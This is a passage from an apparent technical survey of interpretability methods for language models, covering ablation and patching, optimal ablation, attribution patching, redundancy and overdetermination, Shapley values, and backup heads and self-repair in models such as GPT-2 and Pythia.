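The equality also fails for targets that aren't linear in the components. The squaring neuron with inputs 2 and 1 outputs 9. Zeroing the first input lowers the output by 8, and zeroing the second lowers it by 5. These effects sum to 13, so no decomposition of the 9 can match both.

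Researchers can also measure a direct effect by experiment. Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023), in *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, gave GPT-2 small sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", which the model should complete with a number above 32. They scored the model by the total probability of the years after the start year minus the total probability of the other years. They used path patching, a technique from Wang and colleagues' work on IOI, to change what one component sends along one route. To find the direct effect of MLP layer 10, they replaced what the layer adds to the final sum with what it would add on another prompt, while layer 11 still received the original. MLP layers 8 to 11 and attention head 9.1 had the largest direct effects. Direct logit attribution could not have given exactly these numbers, because the score is a difference of probabilities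 and the replacement isn't zero.

### When the two numbers coincide

A component's contribution equals its total effect if its replacement contributes nothing, the final divisor doesn't change, and the changes in later contributions sum to zero.

McGrath and colleagues replace outputs with those from other prompts, and consider the replacement's contribution typically negligible if those prompts are well chosen. This is plausible for factual questions, since a layer's output on an unrelated question is unlikely to favour the right answer. The assumption can be badly wrong in the IOI task. If the other prompt swaps the roles of Mary and John, a name mover copies "John" there, and its replacement output contributes about as much against "Mary" as the original did in favour.

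An ordinary ablation also recomputes the final divisor. In the example above, the logit difference after removing A was 2.7 with the divisor frozen. If removing A makes the divisor 10% smaller, the logit difference becomes 2.7 / 0.9 = 3.0, and the total effect falls from 0.8 to 0.5 even though no later component's output changes.

The architecture guarantees the condition on later contributions only for the last MLP layer of GPT-2 small, since no component comes after it. Head 9.9 is followed by the MLP in its own layer and by two more layers, and the contributions of all these components can change when the head is ablated. These changes may add to the loss instead of compensating for it, which makes the total effect larger than the contribution. They may also cancel out. If one later component's contribution rises by 0.6 and another's falls by 0.6, the total effect equals the contribution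 even though both components changed. Detecting such changes requires comparing each later contribution between the two runs.

### The effect depends on the replacement

Pearl's definitions all contain a reference value, and a component's effect can vary greatly depending on which value is chosen. Suppose B always contributes 1.7 minus 0.6 times A's contribution, which fits the numbers above. Suppose A contributes 1.5 on an average sentence and −2.0 on a sentence with the names' roles swapped.

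| A's output replaced by | Contribution of the replacement | Direct effect | Total effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| zero | 0 | 2.0 | 0.8 |
| its average | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| its output with the roles swapped | −2.0 | 4.0 | 1.6 |

A's contribution is 2.0 in every row. Its total effect ranges from 0.2 to 1.6, and none of these values is more correct than the others. The average output still raises the logit difference by 1.5, so the second row measures only the effect of what is specific to this sentence. The swapped output favors the wrong name, so the last row also includes the resulting drop in the logit difference.

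*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) puts all these replacements on one scale. It uses pairs of statements, one true and one false, that differ only in the fact asserted. For a given unit in the model, +1 is its activation on the actual statement, −1 is its activation on the partner, and 0 is the midpoint. If the unit's activation is 2.0 on the actual statement and 1.0 on the partner, the midpoint is 1.5 and setting the activation to zero gives −3, well outside the range between the two natural values. If the activations are 2.0 and −2.0, zero is exactly the midpoint.

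Zero ablation therefore has different effects on different pairs, and the experimenter doesn't control which effect each pair gets. Mean ablation is near the midpoint on average over many pairs, but it can be far from it for pairs whose two activations are close together. The scale requires a well-matched partner for every prompt, and Ahmad and colleagues tested it only on true/false judgements and the IOI task.

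### Optimal ablation

In *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, Li and Janson try to remove the arbitrariness by stating that an ablation should measure how well the model could have performed without the component. Replacing a component's output removes information about the input, which they call deletion, and can also insert misleading information, which they call spoofing. Both can damage performance, but only deletion reflects what the component was supplying. In spoofing, later layers may treat the prompt as a different one or receive a combination of signals that never occurred in training.

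Their solution is to replace the component's output with the constant that does the least damage:

$$a^* = \arg\min_a \; \mathbb{E}_{x}\; L\big(\text{output}(x \mid \text{do}(Z_k = a)),\; \text{output}(x)\big),$$

where $L$ is a loss that measures how far the altered model's output is from the original model's output. There is no formula for $a^*$, so Li and Janson start from the average output and improve it by gradient descent.

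They prove that no replacement chosen independently of the input can give a smaller average loss than the constant $a^*$. A random replacement, such as the component's output on a randomly drawn prompt, has an expected loss equal to the average of the losses from its possible values. Each of those values is a constant, so none gives a smaller loss than $a^*$, and neither does their average. Zero and the mean are also constants, so they can't do better than $a^*$.

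For the median component on the IOI task, optimal ablation caused 11.1% as much loss as zero ablation, 33.0% as much as mean ablation, and 17.7% as much as resampling, which uses the component's output on another random prompt. Since none of these replacements depends on the input, Li and Janson attribute the additional loss from the other three methods to spoofing. If they are right, most of the damage from zero ablation in this task comes from the zeros rather than the missing information.

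They also compared the methods with counterfactual ablation, which uses a matching sentence with different names. They consider it the best of the older methods when such a sentence exists. Optimal ablation ranked components most similarly to counterfactual ablation, with a rank correlation of 0.907. The correlation was about 0.83 for both mean ablation and resampling, and 0.59 for zero ablation.

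Optimal ablation also uses a reference value that depends on the set of prompts. Like an average over IOI sentences, the constant that minimizes the loss may still carry the information that a name occurs twice. If it does, a head that detects the repetition will seem dispensable. The loss also doesn't show the direction of the effect, because it measures only how far the altered output is from the original. Removing either a name mover or a negative name mover increases it.

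### Attribution patching estimates an effect

Measuring total effects takes at least one run of the model per component and prompt. Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*, describes a faster approximation based on the gradient, which states how quickly the output changes as each activation changes. For removing a component, the estimate is

$$\text{effect} \approx (z_k - z'_k)^{\top}\, \frac{\partial v}{\partial z_k},$$

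with the gradient taken in the clean run. (Nanda works in the other direction, starting from the altered prompt and estimating what restoring a clean activation would do.) Two forward passes and one backward pass give the estimates for all components at once. For every head at every position of a 100-token prompt in GPT-2 XL, a larger version of GPT-2, Nanda puts the saving at about 30,000-fold.

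Despite its name, the formula measures effect rather than contribution, because it contains a replacement value and its gradient runs through every later component. In the example, raising A's contribution by 1 raises the logit difference by 1 directly and lowers it by 0.6 through B, so the gradient is 0.4. Zero ablation removes 2.0, and multiplying that by the gradient gives 0.8, A's total effect. If we held B and everything else at their clean outputs, the gradient would be 1 and the formula would return 2.0, A's contribution.

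The estimate was exact here because B responds in proportion to the change in A. Suppose instead that B switches between two values, contributing 0.5 while A is above 1.0 and 1.7 once A falls below it. The total effect of zeroing A is still 0.8, but a small change to A doesn't change B, so the gradient is 1 and the estimate is 2.0. Li and Janson object to gradients as measures of importance because a gradient describes only small changes around the present state. Nanda reports that the approximation is decent for small pieces, such as one head's output, and bad for large ones, such as the whole residual stream. Cancellation between opposing paths can also make it inaccurate.

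The estimate for an attention layer is the sum of the estimates for its heads, but estimates from different layers can't be added this way. The estimate for a head in layer 7 already includes its effect through the heads in layer 8, so adding the two layers' estimates counts that part twice. Nanda recommends using the method to find candidates and then checking them with actual patching.

### The greater-than test

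For their patching experiments on years, Hanna and colleagues made a contrasting prompt by changing the last two digits of the start year to 01, so that "1732" became "1701". A component that normally promotes years above 32 will then promote years above 01, including many that are wrong for the original prompt. They used the results to assemble a circuit of MLP layers 8 to 11 and several attention heads that pass on the start year.

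Ferrando and Voita examined the same task with their information flow routes. They counted how often each head of GPT-2 small appeared among the important routes on the original prompts and on the contrasting ones. With the start year 01, the heads that mattered for the original task mattered just as much. Ferrando and Voita point out that the model still has to compare years after "1701", since "00" would be a wrong answer. With 00, the greater-than heads became less important. They say the 01 result contradicts the original work, and they take the difference between 01 and 00 as evidence that patching is fragile, because its results depend on a template that a person chose.

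I would expect both findings about 01 to be true together.

A head that passes on the start year does so in both prompts, so it appears among the important routes in both, but it passes on 32 in one and 01 in the other. Patching measures the effect of exchanging these outputs, which can be large even if the head is equally active in both runs. Hanna and colleagues measured a score of 81.7% for the model on the original prompts. When they gave the circuit's components the 01 prompts and the rest of the model the original ones, the score fell to −36.6%.

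The result for 00 is harder to interpret. Ferrando and Voita judged it by their own importance scores and did not repeat the patching with the new template. GPT-2's tokeniser also treats "1700" as a single token, so the model never saw "17" followed by "00" in normal text, which is why Hanna and colleagues excluded such years from their data. The greater-than heads may matter less after "1700" because almost any year is a valid answer, or because the input is unfamiliar.

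Ferrando and Voita's results on the IOI task show the same difference between the two measures more cleanly. Their routes contained most of the heads in Wang and colleagues' circuit, plus several almost always present heads that the patched circuit leaves out. These generic heads disappeared when Ferrando and Voita subtracted the results for contrasting sentences with three different names. The equation above accounts for this. If a head outputs the same vector on both sentences, then $z'_k = z_k$, so the replacement changes nothing and every effect is zero, however large the head's contribution is.

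### Is patching fragile?

One reply to Ferrando and Voita is that the contrast helps define the question. Nanda makes this point about an IOI pair that differs only in which name the last clause repeats. Patching between the two sentences traces how the model keeps track of that name, but not how it predicts that a name comes next, which Nanda describes as intended. Studying the second question requires a different contrast. *Information Flow Routes* itself uses contrasting sentences to separate the heads specific to IOI from the generic ones. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026) applies the same principle by evaluating a circuit only together with a stated rule for replacing everything outside it.

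Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) conclude in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* that the task a circuit has to perform depends on the ablation used to test it. This supports the reply that different procedures measure different things. But they also found that scores for how well a circuit reproduces the model's behaviour were highly sensitive to seemingly insignificant changes in method. The reply is therefore little help if researchers can't tell when two procedures measure different things.

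Two measurements of a component's effect can disagree because the input was altered differently. In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) either added strong random noise to the embeddings of key words or swapped in similar words, then restored one part of the model at a time. In GPT-2 XL, the MLP layers' effect on recalling facts peaked clearly around layer 16 with noise, but the peak was much weaker with swapped words. On the IOI task, the two methods picked out different sets of heads. With noise, head 0.10 appeared to harm performance, although it helps the model detect the repeated name. Zhang and Nanda found that the noise had largely destroyed the head's usual attention pattern. They suspect that noise pushes the model into states it never normally enters, and they recommend swapping words.

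The choice of contrast may affect the size of the circuit more than the mechanism found. *Induction Meets Biology* (2026) studied how protein language models, which are trained on amino-acid sequences, detect repeated stretches, and compared several ways of altering the input. All of them recovered a shared core. The smallest circuits for approximate repeats came from substitutions based on BLOSUM, a standard table of how readily one amino acid replaces another. These circuits lay largely inside those found with the other methods, and they still reproduced much of the model's behaviour when tested with the other alterations. The evidence comes from one kind of task, but it tests Ferrando and Voita's criticism more directly than their own experiment did, because the study repeated the circuit search under each contrast.

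*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) describes a circuit-finding competition that avoided the problem by supplying one altered input for each original. All entrants' methods therefore used the same replacements, which made their scores comparable, but only for the differences between those paired inputs.

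## Redundant components: each contributes, none is needed alone

Components are redundant when several of them are active in the clean run and each suffices for the same result. An ordinary ablation replaces only one component, so the others may be enough to preserve the result, in which case the measured effect is close to zero. Backup heads can also preserve a result, but they contribute little until another head is ablated.

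### A plain sum hides nothing

Suppose two heads contribute $a$ and $b$ to the logit difference, and no later component's output depends on either head. Removing the first head lowers the logit difference by $a$, and removing both lowers it by $a + b$, so each head's effect equals its contribution, even if the two heads write identical vectors.

A researcher who checks only the model's top answer can still miss the heads' contributions. Suppose three heads each contribute 1.5 and everything else contributes −1.0, for a logit difference of 3.5. Removing one head leaves 2.0 and removing two leaves 0.5, so the model still gives the right answer. Removing all three leaves −1.0, and the answer changes. Judged by accuracy, no head seems to matter when removed alone, but if we remove them one after another, the last one seems to account for the whole effect. Heimersheim and Nanda warn about both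 mistakes and recommend continuous measures for exploratory work because many components usually contribute to a result.

In *Vision-Default, Prior-Override*, Lietzow, Bitterman and colleagues (2026) ablated attention heads in models that process both images and text, and counted how many answers changed. They showed the models a picture of, say, a blue strawberry and asked what colour a strawberry usually is. In each model they identified a small group of heads that support the answer from memory, "red". Qwen-VL 7B has 21 such heads, and setting all their outputs to zero at the last position flipped 68.4% of the correct answers to the colour in the picture. A count of flipped answers could miss a head whose ablation lowers the margin between the two colours without reversing it, so a researcher testing these heads one at a time should also measure the margin.

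### A ceiling hides both

For redundancy to hide components from a continuous measure, something between them and the output has to be nonlinear. The simplest example is a later component that adds up its inputs but can't exceed 1:

$$y = \min(1,\; a + b), \qquad a = b = 1.$$

The inputs sum to 2, and the output is 1. If we set $a$ to zero, the output is $\min(1, 0 + 1) = 1$, so removing $a$ has an effect of 0. Removing $b$ also has an effect of 0. If we set both to zero, the output is 0, so the joint effect is 1. Attribution patching also estimates an effect of 0 for $a$, because a small change in $a$ leaves the sum above 1, where the gradient is zero.

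Contribution methods disagree about this example. Splitting the output in proportion to the inputs gives each input 0.5. The contextual decomposition of Hsu and colleagues assigns to the relevant part whatever depends on that part alone. With $a$ as the relevant part, $a$ gets $\min(1, 1) = 1$ and $b$ gets 0. With $b$ as the relevant part, $b$ gets 1 and $a$ gets 0. Each run divides the output exactly, but the contribution of $a$ from the first run and that of $b$ from the second sum to 2.

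There is no error in the arithmetic. The isolated-part rule measures what an input does alone, and ablation measures what is lost without it. If the output is zero when both inputs are absent, the two are related by

$$\text{value of } a \text{ alone} = \text{joint effect} - \text{effect of removing } b.$$

The output with only $a$ present equals the full output minus the effect of removing the other component, $b$. For two redundant components that can each produce the full output of 1 alone, this gives $1 = 1 - 0$. For the neuron that squares the sum of $a = 2$ and $b = 1$, it gives $4 = 9 - 5$. In a plain sum, the output with only $a$ present is the same as the effect of removing $a$.

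The inputs become more redundant as their total exceeds the ceiling by more, and removing either one then has a smaller effect. With $a = b = 0.5$, the total just reaches the ceiling, and each input has an effect of 0.5. With $a = b = 0.75$, removing one input lowers the output from 1 to 0.75, so each has an effect of 0.25, while the joint effect is still 1.

Attention weights in GPT-2 small can't exceed 1, which gives them a ceiling like that of $\min(1, a+b)$, although no component computes that function. For example, a name mover might have equal match scores for "Mary" and "John", except that two earlier heads each lower the score of "John" by 4. With both heads active, the name mover puts 99.97% of its attention on "Mary". This falls to 98.2% with one head removed and 50% with both removed. Ablating either head alone therefore makes it seem almost irrelevant, while decomposing the match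 score before the softmax shows that each head changes it by 4. The choice of target can determine whether a researcher sees redundant components at all.

### Mueller's argument about overdetermination

Philosophers call an outcome overdetermined when several causes occur and each would have been enough on its own. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) illustrates this with an example from Ned Hall. Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle at the same time, and it shatters. It would still have shattered if only one of them had thrown. If a cause is something without which the outcome wouldn't have happened, neither rock caused the bottle to shatter, which is hard to accept.

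Mueller argues that interpretability research has the same problem. Most causal methods change one component and check whether the output changes. When several components are each sufficient for the output, changing any one of them leaves it the same, so the test misses them all. Neural networks contain a lot of redundancy, so these methods must systematically miss components that help produce the behaviour. In his neural example, two neurons both raise the activation of a third, which is already near the upper plateau of its response. The two neurons needn't have the same role in general. One might respond to geographical terms and the other to political terms, but on a narrow set of questions they can have nearly the same effect on a component that predicts country names.

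Mueller cites studies that found redundancy in pretrained networks, including in how they handle grammatical agreement. He also notes that engineers can prune networks, or train smaller ones to imitate them, without much loss. Successful pruning doesn't establish redundancy, though, since the network may not use the removed components at all. We have to remove components together to tell the two cases apart. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* describes a study of a model with 48 attention heads, in which ablating one head at a time substantially reduced translation quality for only 17 of them. The researchers then removed the heads with the smallest effects step by step, retesting the remaining heads after each removal. If two of the 31 heads with little individual effect were redundant with each other, deleting both based on the first test would have removed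 something the model needs.

Mueller's main remedy is to search over sets of components instead of single ones. Testing every set is infeasible, so he suggests greedy search, which builds up a set one component at a time, as a possible compromise. Greedy search is least reliable when components are redundant, which is the case he is most concerned about. With $\min(1, a+b)$, the first step finds an effect of 0 for $a$, $b$ and every irrelevant component, so it gives no reason to start with $a$ or $b$. Mueller also recommends more varied inputs, since two components that agree on one kind of text may differ on another. He further suggests injecting a high activation into an inactive component to see whether the behaviour appears.

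One objection is that it is acceptable to miss some components. Mueller replies that networks may encode some kinds of information more redundantly than others, so the omissions would bias the overall picture as well as leave it incomplete. Another objection is that networks are continuous, and partial causes still have small measurable effects. He agrees that this makes partial causes easier to handle, but notes that researchers usually choose a circuit's components by applying a threshold, which removes the small effects again.

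The argument shows that single ablations can miss redundant components, but not how often they do. Mueller says that nobody had yet demonstrated simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model. He adds that when several components support the same result, their effects are often additive, and single ablations can then find all of them.

*Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer* (2026) reports a result closer to what Mueller predicted, though in a language model with unusual, purpose-built MLP layers. Ablating a unit that separates function words from content words changed next-token predictions by less than 0.001 nats, a negligible amount. The paper attributes this to training having spread the feature redundantly over many units, and reports that ablating a whole block did more damage than the single ablations would suggest. It recommends removing the feature's direction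 from the activations, which removes the feature from all the units carrying it at once. This avoids having to find the right set of units, but it requires knowing the direction and also removes anything else the network writes along it.

### Removing and restoring

We can also find redundant components by reversing the experiment. In noising, we remove a component from the clean run by giving it the output it has on an altered prompt. In denoising, we start with a run on the altered prompt and restore one component's clean output. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that the two methods are not symmetric, and use two small circuits to explain why.

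In an OR circuit, component C is active if A or B is. Removing A from the clean run changes nothing because B is still active, but restoring A in the altered run switches C on. In an AND circuit, C is active only if both A and B are. Removing A from the clean run switches C off, but restoring A in the altered run does nothing because B still has its altered output. Removal therefore finds both inputs of an AND circuit but misses those of an OR circuit, while restoration does the opposite.

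The function $\min(1, a+b)$ is an OR circuit when the inputs are 0 or 1. Restoring $a$ while $b$ is zero raises the output from 0 to 1. Restoration measures what a component achieves without the others, so it gives each input 1, for a total of 2, as the isolated-part rule does.

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, used this difference to sort the connections in a circuit. They search for the circuit twice, once by removing connections and once by restoring them. They label connections found only in the first search AND, those found only in the second OR, and those found in both ADDER, meaning that the inputs add up.

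Most circuit searches rely on removal alone. A search that tests one connection at a time and deletes the unneeded ones will delete the first input it tests in an OR circuit and keep the second, which is then needed. The order of the tests therefore determines which input survives. A search based on gradients misses both inputs. To check how arbitrary the resulting circuits are, Chen, Yang and colleagues ran searches for the IOI task in GPT-2 small with 30 random seeds, comparing searches that only remove with searches that combine both tests. For a method that learns which connections to keep, pairs of 1,000-edge circuits differed in about 90 more edges when the search used removal alone. For a gradient method, the increase was about 5 edges, which fits the expectation that it misses OR inputs consistently instead of choosing one at random.

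In the IOI circuit, the inputs of an OR structure almost always came from components with the same function, while AND structures tended to combine different functions. This is what we would expect if OR inputs are interchangeable. Chen, Yang and colleagues also report that removing a single OR connection barely changes the model's output, but this result is partly built into the labels, since a connection gets the OR label only if the removal search leaves it out. The labels also depend on how many connections each search keeps. If one search is stricter than the other, a connection with a purely additive effect can miss one cutoff and get the wrong label. They give both circuits about the same number of connections, which reduces the problem but doesn't show that the cutoffs match for any particular connection.

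The combined circuits reproduced the model's behaviour about as well as the ordinary ones, but deleting a combined circuit made the rest of the model perform worse than deleting an ordinary one did. A circuit needs only one input from each OR structure to reproduce the behaviour, whereas all of the inputs must be deleted to stop it. A search that rewards small circuits therefore tends to leave out redundant components.

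Ablation and restoration can identify quite different heads as important. Gupta, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Where Computation Lives Inside TabPFN*, studied TabPFN-2.5, a transformer that predicts values in a table from example rows it receives as input. The part they examined has 18 layers with three attention heads each. On one task, predicting $a \cdot b + c$ from three columns, ablating head 2 in layer 0 had an effect of 0.076 standard deviations, about five times as large as that of any other head. Restoration made three heads in the middle and later layers look about equally important. The highest score among the heads numbered 2 was 0.228, in layer 6, and heads 0 and 1 reached similar scores in layers 13 and 12.

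Redundancy could explain why the later heads have small ablation effects and large restoration scores, but so could their dependence on earlier layers. A head's clean output in layer 6 reflects the clean computation in the layers before it, so restoring that output also restores part of their work. The head in layer 0 has no earlier layers to draw on. Gupta and colleagues tested only two synthetic datasets. On the second, the largest ablation effect was in layer 16, and some restorations pushed the prediction further from its clean value, perhaps because a clean activation doesn't fit with the altered activations around it. To show that the later heads are redundant, the researchers would have to ablate several of them together.

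### Ablating several components together

A joint ablation replaces a whole set of components in one run. Comparing it with the single ablations shows how much the components depend on each other. Write $E_A$ and $E_B$ for the effects of removing A and B alone, and $E_{AB}$ for the effect of removing both. The interaction between them is

$$I_{AB} = E_{AB} - E_A - E_B .$$

For a plain sum the interaction is 0. For $\min(1, a+b)$ it is $1 - 0 - 0 = 1$. A positive interaction indicates redundancy, since removing both components reduces the output by more than the two single ablations combined. For the squaring neuron the interaction is $9 - 8 - 5 = -4$. The two inputs amplify each other, so each single ablation removes the part of the output that they produce together, and adding the single effects counts that part twice.

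Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, give the general definition for sets of any size. For three components,

$$I_{ABC} = E_{ABC} - E_{AB} - E_{AC} - E_{BC} + E_A + E_B + E_C .$$

Suppose three inputs of 1 feed a component that computes $\min(1, a+b+c)$. Removing any one or two of them has no effect, so all the pairwise interactions are 0. Only removing all three has an effect, with $I_{ABC} = 1$. Testing every pair therefore cannot rule out redundancy. GPT-2 small has 144 heads, which form 10,296 pairs, 487,344 triples and about $2 \times 10^{43}$ sets in total. Gong and colleagues avoid listing the sets by removing a known group of heads first and then testing the others one at a time, a method designed to find backup heads.

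Published joint ablations show both positive and negative interactions. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) studied induction heads, which help a model continue a sequence it has seen before, and the larger community of heads around them. In four models, the separate effects of ablating the five main induction heads and ablating the rest of their community added up to well over the effect of ablating the whole community. This is a negative interaction, the opposite of redundancy. We would expect this if both groups are needed, because removing either one then does much of the damage, and removing the other as well adds less.

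*Gotta Catch them all* (2026) compared joint and single ablations of heads involved in three kinds of sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with its user. For one kind, the joint effect of ten heads was 0.963 times the sum of their single effects, so the effects were nearly additive. For the other two, it was 1.27 to 1.48 times the sum, which the paper takes as a sign that the heads depend on each other. This interpretation is uncertain because the paper measured effects with KL divergence, which captures how far the model's whole output distribution moves and, for small changes, grows with the square of the change in the logits. If two heads each shift the same logit by the same small amount, removing both doubles the shift but roughly quadruples the KL divergence. The joint effect is then about twice the sum of the single effects, even though the logit shifts are exactly additive. A ratio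 above 1 is better evidence of redundancy when effects are measured by logit difference.

Researchers can also sample combinations instead of testing them all, as *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) does for small pieces of a model's weight matrices. Each piece has an importance between 0 and 1, and the model's output has to stay the same when any of the pieces are scaled down to any strength between their importance and 1. The method draws some combinations at random and searches for others that change the output most. In $\min(1, a+b)$, this test would not allow an importance of 0 for both inputs, because one of the combinations then sets both to zero. It would allow 1 for $a$ and 0 for $b$, since the output stays at 1 whatever happens to $b$. It would also allow 0.5 for each, so the test doesn't determine how to divide the importance between them.

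### Shapley values

Shapley values, which come from the theory of cooperative games, do make that division. Let $v(S)$ be the output when the components in the set $S$ are intact and all the others are ablated. Start with everything ablated, restore the components one at a time in some order, and credit each with the change in output when it returns. A component's Shapley value is its average credit over all possible orders. For $n$ components,

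$$\phi_k = \frac{1}{n!} \sum_{\pi} \Big[ v\big(P_k^{\pi} \cup \{k\}\big) - v\big(P_k^{\pi}\big) \Big],$$

where $\pi$ runs over the orders and $P_k^{\pi}$ is the set of components restored before $k$. Within each order, the credits add up to the clean output minus the output with everything ablated, so the averages add up to the same amount.

With $\min(1, a+b)$, whichever input is restored first raises the output from 0 to 1, and the other then adds nothing. Averaged over the two orders, $a$ and $b$ each have a Shapley value of 0.5. For the squaring neuron, the input of 2 adds 4 if it is restored first and 8 if it is restored second, for an average of 6. The input of 1 adds 1 or 5, for an average of 3.

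*Mechanist* (2026) lists the axioms that characterise Shapley values. The shares add up to the output, an absent input gets nothing, and an input's share can't fall if the model changes in a way that makes the input add at least as much in every combination. Few other rules for dividing a nonlinear value have a justification like this. But satisfying the axioms doesn't make the shares a description of how the components work together, as three functions of two inputs show, each with $a = b = 1$:

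| Function | Effect of removing one input | Effect of restoring one input | Joint effect | Interaction | Shapley value of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\min(1, a+b)$, an OR | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| $(a+b)/2$, a plain sum | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| $\min(a, b)$, an AND | 1 | 0 | 1 | −1 | 0.5 |

Each input's Shapley value is 0.5 in every row, although either input is enough in the first row and both are necessary in the last. In those two rows, restoring an input changes the output by either 0 or 1, depending on whether the other input is already present, and the Shapley value is the average of these two effects.

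With many components, most of the runs in the average are very different from the clean run. When heads are restored in a random order, the number restored before a given head is equally likely to be anything from none to all of the others. In GPT-2 small, about half of the runs averaged for each head have more than 70 of the 144 heads ablated, and the model may not be able to do the task at all with that many missing. Like any effect, the credits also depend on what replaces the ablated outputs.

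Exact Shapley values require a run for every set of components, so researchers estimate them by sampling. For GPT-2 small, one random order takes about 144 runs, the same as ablating every head once, and 1,000 orders take about 144,000 runs per prompt. *A Game Theoretic Free Energy Analysis of Higher Order Synergy* (2026) uses a shortcut that adds half of each of a head's pairwise interactions to its individual term. The shortcut is exact for two components but can fail for three. For $\min(1, a+b+c)$ with three inputs of 1, it gives each input 0 instead of the Shapley value of one third, because the single effects and pairwise interactions are all 0.

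The choice of $v$ also matters. In that paper, the value of a set of heads is the entropy of where they attend, not the model's output. *Gradient-Stable Attention Heads Signal LLM Correctness* (2026) computes Shapley values for heads in a separate classifier that predicts whether the model's answer is right. A head can be a useful signal for that classifier without affecting the answer.

Even when $v$ is the model's output, a component's Shapley value depends on how many other components do the same thing. If ten components each suffice for the same result, each has a Shapley value of 0.1. A researcher who keeps only components with values above 0.2 will discard all ten, although ablating them together removes the result.

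## Backup heads and self-repair

Backup heads contribute almost nothing in the clean run, while redundant components are active, but ablation alone can't always distinguish them. Suppose head A contributes 2 to the logit difference, and head B contributes nothing unless A's output is zero, in which case B contributes 2. In a second circuit, two active heads each supply 2 to a later component whose output is capped at 2. In both circuits, ablating either head alone leaves the result at 2, and ablating both reduces it to 0.

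| Left intact | A and its backup B | Two active inputs under a ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 2 | 2 |
| Either one alone | 2 | 2 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 |

Ablating these components, singly or jointly, gives the same results in both systems. Any measure computed from those results must also be the same, so the interaction is 2 and each Shapley value is 1 in both columns. The systems differ in the clean run, where B contributes nothing in one system, while both inputs are active in the system with the ceiling.

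### How the IOI backups came to light

Wang and colleagues noticed that each class of heads in the IOI circuit had several members, and wanted to check that they hadn't missed any name movers. They ablated all three known name movers at once and were surprised that the logit difference fell by only 5%. They then repeated their search for heads with a direct effect on the output, this time in the ablated model, and found heads that had taken over the name movers' role. They called the eight with the largest direct effects backup name movers.

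These heads behaved in different ways before the ablation. Four closely resembled name movers, two attended equally to both names and copied both, one mostly copied the first "John", and one seemed to copy the subjects of clauses. A head that copies both names equally writes a large vector but contributes almost nothing to the logit difference, so "idle" here means idle only by that measure.

The backups also exposed a weakness in how researchers check circuits. A simpler circuit without the backups or the negative name movers came within 0.1 of the full model's logit difference, while the complete 26-head circuit missed it by 0.46. By that test, leaving the backups out looks like an improvement. Wang and colleagues therefore added a completeness test. For a set of heads $K$ inside the circuit, they compared

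$$\big|\,F(\text{circuit without } K) - F(\text{model without } K)\,\big|,$$

where $F$ is the average logit difference. If $K$ is the three name movers, the model still does well but the simpler circuit doesn't, so the gap is large. The full circuit passed when they removed one class of heads at a time. A greedy search then found sets of heads, usually from several classes, for which the gap was as large as 3.09. The model's logit difference is only 3.56, so the circuit still lacked something that matters under ablation.

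### The Hydra effect

McGrath and colleagues looked for the same behaviour in a larger model on a different task. They gave the 32-layer, 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model 1,209 factual prompts, such as one asking which sport Honus Wagner played. For each prompt, they recorded every layer's contribution to the logit of the model's top answer. They then replaced the output of one attention or MLP layer with its output on another prompt, let the later layers recompute, and recorded the contributions again. They averaged the results over 15 replacement prompts.

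In the first examples in "The Hydra Effect", ablating attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 contribute considerably more, while most other attention layers barely changed. The paper named this effect after the monster that grows new heads when someone cuts one off. It acknowledges that the comparison is loose, because the logit usually still ends up lower than before the ablation.

Across all the prompts, a layer's direct effect was a poor guide to its total effect except in the late layers. Early layers had large total effects and almost no direct effect. In the middle layers, changes in later layers made up for much of what ablation removed. The last layers have little after them that could respond to ablation, so their direct and total effects were close.

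The compensation was most regular at layer 23, where a straight line relating a layer's direct effect to the response of later layers explained 92% of the variance. That figure measures how predictable the response was. The line would explain 100% even if later layers always restored exactly a tenth of the loss. The slope of the line measures the size of the response, and it was below one at every layer past layer 13. McGrath and colleagues estimate that the response restored about 70% of the logit lost when a middle layer was ablated. If such a layer contributes 2.0, ablating it lowers the logit by about 0.6.

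The 92% figure is weak evidence for backup heads in particular. After ablation at layer 23, almost all of the response came from MLP layers that lowered the top answer's logit less than before. Attention layers accounted for much more of the response when the ablated layer was earlier in the network.

### Single heads on ordinary text

Removing a whole layer is a drastic change, and factual prompts are a narrow kind of text. Rushing and Nanda therefore ablated one head at a time on text from the Pile, the dataset used to train the Pythia models. For Pythia-1B they used a million tokens, and they ran similar tests on other Pythia models, GPT-2 and Llama. They replaced each head's output with its output on unrelated text and measured the logit of the correct next token. Self-repair is the part of the direct effect missing from the total effect:

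$$\text{self-repair} = \text{direct effect} - \text{total effect}.$$

Self-repair equals the sum of the changes in later contributions, by the identity derived earlier, plus any change due to the final normalisation. If a helpful head's self-repair is negative, later components contributed less without it, and ablating it lowered the output by more than the head had contributed. Rushing and Nanda call this downstream breakage and set it aside.

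"Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models" averaged each head's self-repair over the 2% of tokens where its direct effect was largest, because most heads write strongly towards the correct token on only a few tokens. Many heads in the later layers of every model showed self-repair. It was usually incomplete, so ablating one of these heads still lowered the correct token's logit by a small but noticeable amount.

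Self-repair varies a lot around these averages. Two heads in Pythia-410M that looked repaired on average had widely scattered results on individual tokens. A third, head 20.14, had substantial direct effects with no clear relation to the effects of ablating it. On some tokens the repair exceeded the original direct effect, so the model gave the correct token a higher logit without the head. Multiplying every ablation effect by a fixed number, such as three, would therefore not correct for self-repair.

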